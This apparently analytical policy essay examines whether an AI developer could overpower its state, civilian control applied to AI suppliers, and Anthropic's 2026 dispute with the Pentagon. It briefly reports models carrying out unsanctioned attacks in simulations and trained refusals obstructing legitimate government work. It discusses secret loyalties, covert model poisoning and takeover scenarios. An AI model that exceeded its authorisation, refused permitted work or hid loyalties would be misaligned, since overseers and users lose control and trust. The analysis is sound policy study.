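1. The leading developers have been within a few months of one another on the relevant measures for the last couple of years.
2. At some point AI may do so much of AI research that progress becomes far faster.
3. A gap of the same length in calendar time would then contain much more progress.
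4. The leader could end up with a model vastly more powerful than every rival's, including any that a government could use to defend itself.

Cotra sees two ways the firm could then threaten the state. The police and armed forces might come to rely entirely on its model, which could be loyal to the company or its chief executive rather than to the lawful chain of command. Or the firm could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

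A hypothetical example shows how her third step works. One firm is three months ahead of its nearest rival when its research speeds up tenfold. The rival reaches the same point three months later and speeds up just as much. If *P*(*t*) is the progress the leader has made by month *t*, measured in months of research at today's pace, the gap between them is *P*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − 3).

| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
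|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The rival is never more than three months behind on the calendar. But once the leader has worked at the faster pace for three months, the gap equals 30 months of progress at today's rate, and it stays that size while both firms work at the same pace. The calculation is only an illustration, and Cotra does not commit to these numbers.

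The British test gives some idea of how much 30 months might matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt on the Zero Energy network, although AISI notes that more time or different prompting might have helped. A November model, about four months later, succeeded every time. If progress were ten times faster, a government that reviewed the technology every six months would see the equivalent of five years of progress at the present pace between reviews.

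### The assumptions behind the calculation

The argument depends mostly on the tenfold speed-up. AI can write code and propose experiments faster, but the experiments still need time on computers. Suppose a fifth of the time in AI research goes on work that AI cannot speed up. Even if everything else became instant, research would go only five times faster, and a three-month lead would equal 15 months of research at the original pace. For research to go ten times faster, AI would have to speed up at least nine-tenths of the work.

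The calculation also assumes that the rival stays three months behind. The rival might catch up by hiring the leader's staff, stealing its weights, learning from published results or training on its model's answers. If it could copy each advance within a month, the gap would amount to ten months rather than 30. There is some evidence that such gaps are shrinking. AISI found in 2026 that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. But AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would match more recent jumps in ability. A leader that kept its best model secret would also be harder to copy.

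A firm would still have to turn even a 30-month gap into power over a state. More research may bring diminishing returns, or produce a model that is brilliant at mathematics but only slightly better at attacking defended networks. Building weapons would still require metal, explosives and a place to make them. Cotra considers it plausible that a firm with sole access to a workforce of superintelligent AI could develop advanced weapons quickly.

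The argument also assumes that the model does what the firm wants. In 2026 several models took actions their developers had not approved. In September, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A firm whose model ignored its instructions could not rely on it to defeat anyone. The model might still endanger the state, but the firm would be another victim rather than a rival power.

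Cotra's conclusion still holds under some weaker assumptions. If progress sped up fivefold, a two-month lead would equal ten months of progress at the present pace. The conclusion does not hold if progress stays near that pace, because a lead of a few months would then equal only a few months of progress.

### What the state keeps

A frontier model needs datacentres, and a datacentre has an address. Most of the things that keep it running are within reach of the government on whose territory it stands:

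- Judges can order a hosting company to disconnect a developer.
- Officials can have the electricity cut off, and soldiers can surround the building if guards refuse to open it.
- Police can arrest directors and question engineers.
- Courts can freeze bank accounts and seize assets.

A firm is also small next to a large country. No company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, whereas the United States accounts for about a quarter. In June 2026 an export order from the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Because the company complied, this did not test what would have happened if it had resisted by every means it had, but nothing suggests that it could have won.

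Employees are a further restraint, and governments do not have to organise it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned four days later after an employee revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The staff were protecting their chief executive, but they showed that the people who nominally control a developer cannot run it without its employees. A chief executive who planned to defy the state would need many of the same people, unless models could do their work.

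These powers take time to use. A court order may take days, while the fastest successful run on Zero Energy took a little over five hours. A government also has to know where the model is running. If a firm had placed copies in several countries, closing the datacentre at home would not stop the copies abroad, although each would be within some government's reach.

The most awkward problem is that the state may depend on the firm. If the army plans operations with the firm's model and the police run their communications through it, cutting off the firm would also take those tools away from the people sent to enforce the order. A model might also secretly serve its developer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that secret loyalties in military systems could be very hard to detect, especially if the developer were technically far ahead of those inspecting its work. The firm might then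 be able to make the state's soldiers and weapons useless whenever it chose.

A state's size also matters. The United States has many cyber specialists, several competing AI suppliers and most of its developers' computers on its own soil. A small country might have none of these. An American firm that could not threaten the US government might still be able to disable the government of such a country. The superiority version, as Smith and Thompson apply it, does not cover that case because it concerns the danger a firm poses to its own state.

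### Forethought's estimates

In November 2026, the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026). It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Routes that involve an AI company's leader but no head of government account for about 8 percentage points of that. The pseudonymous author thinks the 8-point figure is this low mainly because a company's own government can notice its growing power and intervene.

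Both figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who saw a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would put the risk from these routes at about 4%, before adding any risk from futures in which the assumptions fail. The ranges are wide, and they combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model makes the author's judgement more consistent but adds no measurements.

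The 8% is also not the probability that a firm becomes able to beat its own state. Controlling humanity's future requires much more than resisting one government. A firm that gained the ability to beat its government but never used it would breach the superiority version without adding to the 8%.

Presidents, prime ministers or dictators play a part in most of the 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy gaining a lead over democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. If these judgements are roughly right, the danger that Smith and Thompson describe is real but smaller than the danger that a sitting leader will use AI to escape the state's checks on their power. That supports Locke's point about polecats and lions more than it supports giving governments sole control of AI.

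### Signs that a firm is getting close

A government can notice a firm moving towards the power to defeat the state without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. It could see several changes if it looked for them, though some only through inspections. The table compares the position at the start of December 2026 with changes that would be worrying.

| What to watch | Position in December 2026 | Worrying change |
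|---|---|---|
| Attacks on networks | Two models took over a hardened test network with no active defenders | Models repeatedly beat security teams that are watching for them, or solve Irregular's Elite challenges |
| Lead over rivals | Cotra puts the leading firms within months of one another | The same gap in months brings a much larger gap in test results |
| Secret models | Leading firms hold unreleased models; AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release | A firm keeps its best model to itself for long periods and shuts out independent testers |
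| Dependence | Officers estimated that losing Claude would cost them six to twelve months or longer | The armed forces or police cannot operate without one firm's model |
| Physical power | No developer is publicly known to have an armed force of its own | A firm controls automated factories that could make weapons, or datacentres its own state cannot reach |
| Control inside the firm | Firms still need their staff, and their models sometimes disobey | A few people command a reliable AI workforce without needing anyone else |

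One change on its own might mean little. A firm that builds a power station beside its datacentre may only want cheaper electricity. It would be more alarming if the firm also had a secret model years ahead of its rivals, and the army depended on the firm. The clearest sign would be a firm openly ignoring a court order without being punished, but by then the government might be unable to respond.

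Under OpenAI's definition, a model's cyber capability is "Critical" if it meets either of two criteria. The first is planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The second is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. AISI considers that its results support the Critical rating, and they bear mainly on the first criterion. Clear evidence of the second would be a stronger sign of danger to a state, because that criterion covers many real systems at once.

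Anthropic and OpenAI therefore fall between Firm A, which sells a general assistant, and Firm C, which could defeat its own state's forces. OpenAI has a model that, with its safeguards off, can take over a hardened network, which goes beyond the description of Firm A. Anthropic's public results are less directly comparable because AISI has not yet reported tests of Anthropic's models on Zero Energy. Both companies have found weaknesses in cryptography that the NSA took seriously.

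Against the United States, however, both were still much closer to Firm A in December 2026. Neither had publicly shown that it could beat an actively defended network on the scale of a state, and both relied on buildings, electricity and employees that the American government could reach. A large jump in an unreleased model's capabilities could make that assessment wrong before outsiders knew. Even then, the firm would need a way to keep its computers running after the government decided to switch them off.

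## What civilian control of the military asks of a supplier

When a company refuses to sell to an army, attaches conditions to a sale or switches off a service, critics usually appeal to civilian control, the doctrine that armed forces obey elected officials. Scholars of civilian control have mostly written about soldiers, so applying their work to a software company takes some care.

### The division of power in the US Constitution

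The framers of the US Constitution had lived under British troops and, as Brooks recounts, saw a capable army as both a protection for the new republic and the main danger to it. They therefore split authority over the military between the president and Congress, though the Constitution never uses the words "civilian control". Article II makes the president commander in chief. Article I gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the forces, and limits any grant of money for an army to two years.

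*A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) quotes a scholar who says that the president and the defence secretary control how the forces fight, while Congress controls their size, equipment and organisation. A usage restriction on an AI model falls under both kinds of control, because it is a condition on equipment that affects how the forces fight. Someone who tells a company to defer to "the civilians" should therefore specify which civilians, since Congress may want something different from the president.

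### Huntington, Janowitz and Feaver

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) describes a bargain he calls objective control. Politicians decide whom to fight and what to spend. Officers form a separate profession with its own expertise, decide how to fight, and in return stay out of politics. They tell the government what the army needs and advise it on the options, then carry out its decision even if they disagree with it.

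Morris Janowitz argued against the separation in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He thought that military decisions were political by nature and that an army cut off from society might develop interests of its own, so he wanted officers and civilians to make decisions together.

Neither theory gives a supplier a say in how the military fights, though neither implies that a company has to sell the military anything. On Huntington's view, a company that forbids a way of fighting is interfering in the work of professionals who know more about it. For Janowitz, the choice is political, and the people who make it should answer to the public.

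The political scientist Peter Feaver borrowed a model from economics for *Armed Servants* (2003). A principal hires an agent who knows more about the job and may want something different. Officers are the agents. They can "work", which means doing what the civilians asked in the way they asked, or "shirk", for example by dragging their feet, leaking to the press or exaggerating the cost of a plan they dislike. Civilians respond by monitoring and punishing. In a simplified version of the model, an officer shirks when

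*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from shirking, *p* is the chance that the civilians find out and punish it, and *L* is the loss if they do. Suppose the gain is 10 and the loss is 60. With a one-in-four chance of punishment, the expected loss is 15 and the officer works. If monitoring weakens and the chance falls to one in ten, the expected loss is 6 and the officer shirks.

A supplier that has signed a contract makes the same calculation, although the penalty is usually lost business. A firm that earns 1% of its revenue from the army may have little to lose. A supplier would be shirking in Feaver's sense if it promised a model for a task and then secretly trained the model to do the task badly, but not if it openly declined the task.

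### What officers owe elected officials

In September 2022, eight former US defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military post, signed *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022), an open letter on civilian control of the military. No group of that standing had made a joint statement on the subject before, according to CNAS's *Let's Stop Being Cavalier about Civilian Control of the Military* (2022). The letter sets out sixteen principles, under which the three branches of government share civilian control and voters ultimately hold it. Courts exercise their share by ruling on whether orders are lawful. Elected and appointed civilians have a "right to be wrong", so officers must carry out a lawful order even if they think it is a mistake.

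Dunlap (2023) notes that Feaver and Martin Dempsey, a former chairman, were behind the letter, and quotes a Washington Post report that they acted after Donald Trump and his advisers had alarmed Pentagon leaders. But the signatories had served presidents of both parties, and most of the principles were familiar.

Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn explained the duty to obey in a 2021 article, which the National Defense University reprints in teaching material for senior officers. They write that only an order's illegality excuses disobedience, not an officer's private view that it is immoral. They also oppose resignation in protest by the most senior officers, because even a threat to resign would be an attempt to impose the military's preferences, and presidents would start choosing pliable commanders.

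Some of that reasoning applies to companies. A government that feared its suppliers might withdraw could start choosing them for obedience, even if their products were worse. But an officer, unlike a company, holds a public post and has sworn an oath. If a company turns down a contract, officials can still offer it to another one.

### A supplier's place outside the chain

Blankshain describes American civil–military relations as two delegations, in which the public delegates authority to a government and the government delegates the use of force to the military. Orders pass from the president through the defence secretary to commanders and soldiers. Soldiers answer to their commanders, commanders to the president and Congress, and elected officials to the voters.

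A supplier is connected to this chain by contract but is not part of it. Its chief executive is a civilian only in the ordinary sense of not being in uniform, which, as Brooks points out, also covers elementary school pupils. The civilians in "civilian control" are elected or answer to someone elected. Even inside the Pentagon, according to Feaver and Kohn, only the president and the defence secretary may properly give the military an order.

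| | Senior officer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Source of duties | Commission and oath | Contract and ordinary law |
| Declining a lawful task | Not allowed | Allowed before signing; afterwards it depends on the contract |
| Leaving in protest | A strong norm against it | Allowed once the contract ends or permits it |
| Penalties | Dismissal, court martial | Lost business, damages, prosecution for fraud |
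| Answers to | Elected officials | Owners, customers and courts |

One of the letter's principles does require all civilians, sworn or not, to support the Constitution as their highest duty. A supplier therefore may not help with something it knows to be unconstitutional, but the principle does not create a general duty to obey officials.

### The armed-body argument and the interference argument

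People use the doctrine against AI firms in two ways. In the armed-body argument, the firm itself is a dangerous force that elected officials must control, much as they control an army. In the interference argument, the firm is an outsider that interferes with officials' control of their own army.

Feaver identified the problem that best supports the armed-body argument. A society needs an army strong enough to do whatever the civilians ask, yet obedient enough to do only what they authorise. Huntington and the framers shared this worry. Baker's *Private Military Companies and Civil-Military Relations Theory* applies Feaver's model, including monitoring and punishment, to companies that supply armed staff. The argument fits Firm C, which could defeat its own state's forces, and it fits Smith's warning about warlords. Selling to an army does not by itself bring Firm B under the argument, because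 a firm with no power to overthrow anybody does not raise Feaver's problem. Even for Firm C the comparison is incomplete, because the theory of civilian control is largely about keeping an army obedient, and Firm C never agreed to take orders.

The interference argument became common during Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. In February 2026, a contributor to The Washington Times (2026) argued that the company's usage rules undermined civilian control because elected leaders, unlike contractors, answer to voters for the use of force. The contributor added that radar, jet engines and GPS came without a corporate veto. A Fox News opinion piece described the Pentagon's position that commanders must be able to use AI for every lawful purpose without asking a company's permission in real time. Its writer considered both sides' concerns legitimate but objected that the country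 had outsourced strategic control of its most sensitive military algorithms.

Supporters of this argument can cite civilian leaders' right to be wrong, but the letter was telling officers to obey, and none of its sixteen principles mentions suppliers. A supplier may turn down a contract even when the government has every right to make the decision behind it. Once the supplier has signed, though, the government can expect it to deliver what was agreed.

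A better source is the political scientist Lindsay Cohn, whom Blankshain quotes. Cohn finds broad agreement in the literature on three conditions for control. Civilians must have the authority to give orders, nobody may exert undue influence on them as they form the orders, and the military must obey. A supplier would violate the second condition if it threatened to switch off a service during a war unless the government changed its policy. But stating terms before a sale is ordinary bargaining, and officials can refuse them.

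Neither argument applies to Firm A as long as its model poses no threat to the state. The firm has no military customers, and choosing not to seek any does not interfere with officials' control of their army.

### Research on contractors

Military contractors are the closest precedent that scholars have studied at length. Avant and de Nevers (2011), in *Military Contractors & the American Way of War*, report that contractors made up over half of the personnel the United States had deployed in Iraq and Afghanistan since 2003. Contractors relate to the government, the public and the law differently from soldiers, which brings both benefits and risks.

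Cohn (2011), in *It Wasn't In My Contract*, brought together theories of civilian control and compared the features of public and private agents that might affect it. She hypothesizes that democratic principles are more secure when public agents carry out policy. Among the conditions that Cohn thinks strengthen control, Blankshain lists effective monitoring and punishment, a culture of subordination, and goals close to the government's. These conditions suggest a reason for her hypothesis, since a company may have goals of its own, such as profit, and no tradition of subordination.

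This hypothesis concerns who carries out policy, and it does not show that contractors in general escape control. Sullivan (2010), in *Private Force / Public Goods*, argues instead that privatising parts of national security fits constitutional and democratic principles well, and allows more transparency and control than most people assume. He also insists on comparing private force with the available alternatives, which may be no easier for the public to supervise. Brooks gives the example of the CIA's paramilitary staff, who are public employees. Presidents have used both them and contractors in ways that avoid checks by Congress and the courts.

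In her account, the executive often uses contractors to avoid oversight by other civilians. The interference argument leaves this out. A supplier that secretly did whatever a department asked could weaken civilian control more than one that published limits on what it would do, because Congress would not know what to oversee.

Most of this research concerns people who guard convoys, train local forces and run detention facilities. A company that sells software is usually further from the fighting. A company that hosts an AI model falls between the two, because the model can do work that staff would otherwise do, and the company keeps running it after the sale.

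### Starlink and Crimea

The clearest example of a supplier withholding service in a war involves Starlink, which Musk's company SpaceX runs. In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive drone boats. A year later, CNN and The Washington Post reported that Musk had ordered his engineers to turn Starlink off near the coast during the operation. They relied on an excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk.

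That report was wrong on the main point. Snopes (2023) explains that Starlink was not active in the area. The Ukrainians had thought it was, and when they asked Musk to switch it on, he refused. Isaacson conceded the error, and both news organisations issued corrections. The accounts still differ on whether coverage there had ever existed. Musk said it had not, while the Post's correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, stated that he had "already disabled" it before the attack began. In neither version did he cut off the boats on their way to the target. The refusal is also easy to misdate because the story broke in September 2023, and Brooks wrongly places it in that year.

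Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). He later added that US sanctions barred him from providing the service in Crimea without the government's permission. Snopes asked the Treasury to confirm this and had received no reply when it published. Musk also said that he would have obeyed a directive from the president, but that none came.

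Jack Reed, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, responded that no private citizen "can have the last word" on US national security (Dennis and Tiron, 2023, *Elon Musk’s Starlink service denial in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny*). This is the interference argument, but it only partly fits the case. The attack was Ukraine's, and the United States was not paying for Starlink's operations there at the time. Musk is not known to have overridden a decision by any American official. If Musk was right about the sanctions, he was following American law. Reed's complaint is stronger as a criticism of the government, which had left a businessman to decide a question of war and peace.

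A less well-known incident is more troubling. Reuters (2025) reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that around 30 September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut existing Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukraine was counterattacking. At least a hundred terminals went offline, and surveillance drones lost their connection. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result, although Ukraine later retook the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without identifying an error. If the account is right, a supplier cut off a service that soldiers were relying on without warning them.

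The US Defense Department confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine, but disclosed neither the cost nor the terms (Defense News, 2023). By December 2024, Pentagon contracts covered access for 3,000 terminals to Starshield, a more secure military version of Starlink, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024). American officials then had more say over the service. In October 2026, Banco and Slattery (2026) reported in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* that, according to their sources, an order to restrict Ukraine's use of Starshield had come from inside the White House.

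On that account, American civilian control worked, because the government, rather than the supplier, set the limit. It did not help Ukraine, whose elected leaders had no say over a system their army depended on. A state's civilian control covers only its own military, so a foreign customer of an American AI company would be in Ukraine's position. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) quotes a buyer from an allied country who insisted that a service should work if his side was paying for it.

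### If soldiers are not the only ones with coercive power

Brooks doubts that the doctrine still does the job people expect of it. Her argument runs:

1. Scholars treat control of the military as uniquely important because they assume that soldiers alone hold the tools of mass coercion.
2. Companies, wealthy individuals and civilian agencies now hold such tools too.
3. So an obedient army is no longer enough to keep a democracy safe from raw power.

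The US military, for example, relies on Musk's Starlink for some of its command systems. Her argument does not depend on such tools counting as force.

If Brooks is right, civilian control of armies is still necessary. Soldiers can still seize a parliament, and she considers the older dangers serious. The reason for the doctrine also still applies, since people who can coerce a whole society should answer to it, whether or not they are soldiers. But most of the doctrine's methods would not work on a company. The Senate does not confirm a company's engineers, and a court martial cannot try them for disobedience. A legislature that wanted to control such a company would have to write other rules.

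Brooks's argument also counts against giving officials a free hand. In 2025 President Trump removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and many other senior officers. Brooks concludes that civilians were "most assuredly controlling the military", and she saw this as a danger to democracy. A government with complete civilian control of its army can still use it against political opponents. Removing every usage restriction from a military AI contract would give officials more control but could leave citizens less protected from them.

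Congress and the courts have a better claim than the company to act as protector by deciding what the army may do with AI. The framers gave them power over the president rather than relying on an obedient army alone. Voters cannot remove the company's directors, who may drop a restriction when it becomes expensive.

### Five questions about a supplier's limit

For a supplier such as Firm B, the dispute is mostly about whether a particular limit leaves officials in control. These questions help decide that.

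1. **Was it agreed in advance?** Officials who sign a contract with a limit in it are exercising civilian control. They know what they are getting and can plan around it. A limit that the supplier announces later has no such support. The same goes for a refusal trained into the model that nobody mentioned, even if the written terms are generous. A new government may dislike terms its predecessor accepted, but it can renegotiate them or let the contract end.

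2. **Can the state buy elsewhere?** If it can, the limit costs time and money. If it cannot, the limit works much like a veto. In 2025 a satellite analyst told Reuters that no existing system could replace Starlink, and Poland's foreign minister argued that a country at war needs duplicate systems. By December 2026, Musk's limits had sent militaries looking for alternatives, according to Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*. A supplier without rivals can also push up its price, and SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over a Starlink increase during the Iran war, as Jeans (2026), in *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*, reports. For AI, officials should check that the other suppliers do not impose the same limit.

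3. **Can the supplier cut off service during operations?** This matters more than the wording of the limit, because soldiers may die if a tool disappears while they are using it. A supplier can object to a use, and even refuse to renew, without having a switch it can throw in the middle of a battle. A contract can require months of notice, or let the military run the model on its own computers until the work is finished. A rule that commanders must ask permission for each use creates a similar danger.

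4. **Has the legislature spoken?** If a law already forbids the use, the supplier's limit takes nothing away from officials that they were entitled to. If the legislature has expressly approved the use, the supplier is working against a decision by the voters' representatives, though it may still decline to take part. The hardest case is silence, in which a department is relying on its own reading of broad powers. The department still has the authority to decide, but it should not present its preference as the verdict of the people.

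5. **Does the limit bind the whole state or one contract?** "You may not use our model to choose targets" leaves an army free to choose targets by other means. "You may not choose targets with any AI" would be an attempt to make defence policy through a sales agreement. The difference shrinks if the state has nowhere else to buy.

The table applies the questions to both Starlink incidents, and to a version of Firm B that has written its limits into its contract.

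| Question | Crimea refusal | Kherson shut-off, as Reuters reports it | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed in advance? | Apparently not; the Ukrainians expected coverage | No sign of it | Yes |
| Could the state buy elsewhere? | Nothing equivalent | Nothing equivalent | Yes, if rivals offer similar models without the limit |
| Cut-off during operations? | No; Musk refused to extend the service | Yes | Possible if the firm hosts the model and the contract allows it |
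| Had the legislature spoken? | Unclear; Musk cited sanctions | Nothing known | Depends on the use |
| Whole state or one contract? | One service, but with no substitute | One service, but with no substitute | One contract |

A sole supplier that cuts off an army in the field has taken a decision away from elected officials, even if its motives are good and no contract forbids the cutoff. Firm B's limits are compatible with civilian control as long as officials accepted them knowingly and can replace the model without losing service during an operation. If switching would take a year, as some officers feared with Claude, the army should arrange a second supplier or a guaranteed period of continued service before it depends on the first supplier.

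## Worked case: Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude

Anthropic is a real counterpart to Firm B, the supplier that limits how an army may use its model. It sold Claude to the US Defense Department on two conditions, which the Department tried to remove in February 2026. Anthropic refused, and two courts have since ruled on the government's response.

### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

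The fullest account of the facts is in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026. (The Defense Department now also calls itself the Department of War.) American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

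Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit said in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that autonomy here could mean a model picking out a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack were met and launching the strike by itself.

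In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that an executive's questions about a military operation made him doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried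 to stop the use in question, and Amodei had told the Department, before it acted against the company, that he did not object to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, and make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

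Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

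American forces attacked Iran that weekend, and WBUR (2026) reported that they used Claude in the strikes a day after the announcement. This use was consistent with the phase-out but is hard to reconcile with a belief that Claude was an urgent danger to the forces using it.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

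### Whether Anthropic's limits left officials in control

The first of the five questions about a supplier's limit is whether officials agreed to it in advance. Here they had, since both restrictions were in the Department's terms throughout. While the restrictions were in force, one of the Department's agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Department, not Anthropic, wanted to change the terms, and a customer may ask for that when negotiating a new deployment.

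One part of the negotiations is less favourable to Anthropic. Michael declared that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, the company's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer to loosen the restrictions, since without it there would be no exceptions at all. Even so, requiring an officer to phone the company during an emergency gives it a part in an operational decision, whereas commanders could at least plan around a fixed ban.

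Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers, and that none of them had raised these concerns. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. But the wording OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes, and excluded autonomous weapons only where law or Department policy already required human control. OpenAI soon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

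The two companies' terms therefore differed partly in who could change the limits. If the Department relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, OpenAI's limit would relax with it, while Anthropic's would stay until Anthropic agreed to change it. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". The Department had found a supplier willing to accept its main term, although replacing Claude would take time.

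The third question, whether Anthropic could cut off service during an operation, became the most heavily disputed. Michael's four-page memo of 2 March warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Anthropic answered with sworn statements, and Lin's ruling treats the main points as undisputed:

- Anthropic delivers a model to the Department or a main contractor, and after that it cannot access, alter or shut down the model.
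- A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement.
- The Department and outside cloud companies test each replacement, and the Department decides whether to deploy it.
- Anthropic cannot see what the Department's users ask Claude. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

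Anthropic therefore could not switch Claude Gov off the way a developer can switch off an ordinary hosted model. The Department could have kept running the version it had even if Anthropic objected. It could also have broken either of the two limits without Anthropic noticing, because the limits existed only in the contract.

The government later dropped its claim about mid-operation interference, and its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Such poisoning would be shirking in Feaver's sense. Lin found that the government had no articulable basis for suspecting that Anthropic had done this or planned to, and that many defence software suppliers could make the same kind of hidden change.

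Anthropic did have some influence over future versions, because it trains them. The D.C. Circuit notes in its summary that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. One known incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. According to Lin, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the refusals. The incident shows that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence that they threaten soldiers using a different version.

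On the fourth question, Congress had mostly been silent. No statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Department can rewrite its own policy on them. The law on surveillance is more extensive, but Amodei argued in his emails that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, software could assemble a detailed profile of someone from scattered records that are each legal to collect.

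Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that mass surveillance is already unlawful and that autonomous weapons in their present state would probably violate international law. If so, a contract allowing "any lawful purpose" already excluded both, and Anthropic's restrictions should have made no difference. They probably mattered because, under the Department's wording, its own lawyers would normally be the first to decide what is lawful. With an explicit ban, the supplier can point to the contract without first having to win an argument about the Fourth Amendment.

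Finally, Anthropic's terms applied only to the use of Claude under its contract, so the Department remained free to build an autonomous weapon with another company's model. The government's order, by contrast, extended beyond the contract, because Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

### The case that Anthropic breached civilian control

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints. Both statements, like Luckey's point about elected leaders and executives, are versions of the interference argument.

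That argument would be much stronger if Claude were irreplaceable, but Hegseth told Amodei it could be replaced. "Veto" also means the power to block someone else's decision, and by February Anthropic had no technical means of doing that.

A better version of the argument is that commanders plan around their tools, so they need to know that a tool will work when they use it. Michael argued that Anthropic's questions about an operation created doubt about this, even if the company never acted on them. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the dispute had left the Department uncertain whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". That uncertainty is a good reason to stop buying Claude, but a weaker reason to accuse Anthropic of trying to take control of the military.

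The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* makes the narrower complaint that if Anthropic worries about the government's legal power to conduct mass surveillance, it should take the matter to Congress instead of fighting over it in a contract. The institute also recalls that Google left Project Maven, a programme that used AI with military drones, after employees protested, and that Palantir replaced it. The example supports the institute's claim that the military can find willing suppliers, but it also suggests that a company's refusal does little damage to civilian control.

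The Fox News opinion writer who opposed a corporate veto over national defence also supported both of Anthropic's limits in some form. He opposed expanding domestic surveillance in the name of efficiency and insisted on keeping a human in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. He disagreed with Anthropic about who should set the limits.

### The case that it did not

Amodei began his public refusal by conceding that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". He defended the two restrictions on technical and political grounds. Anthropic believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and he argued that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values.

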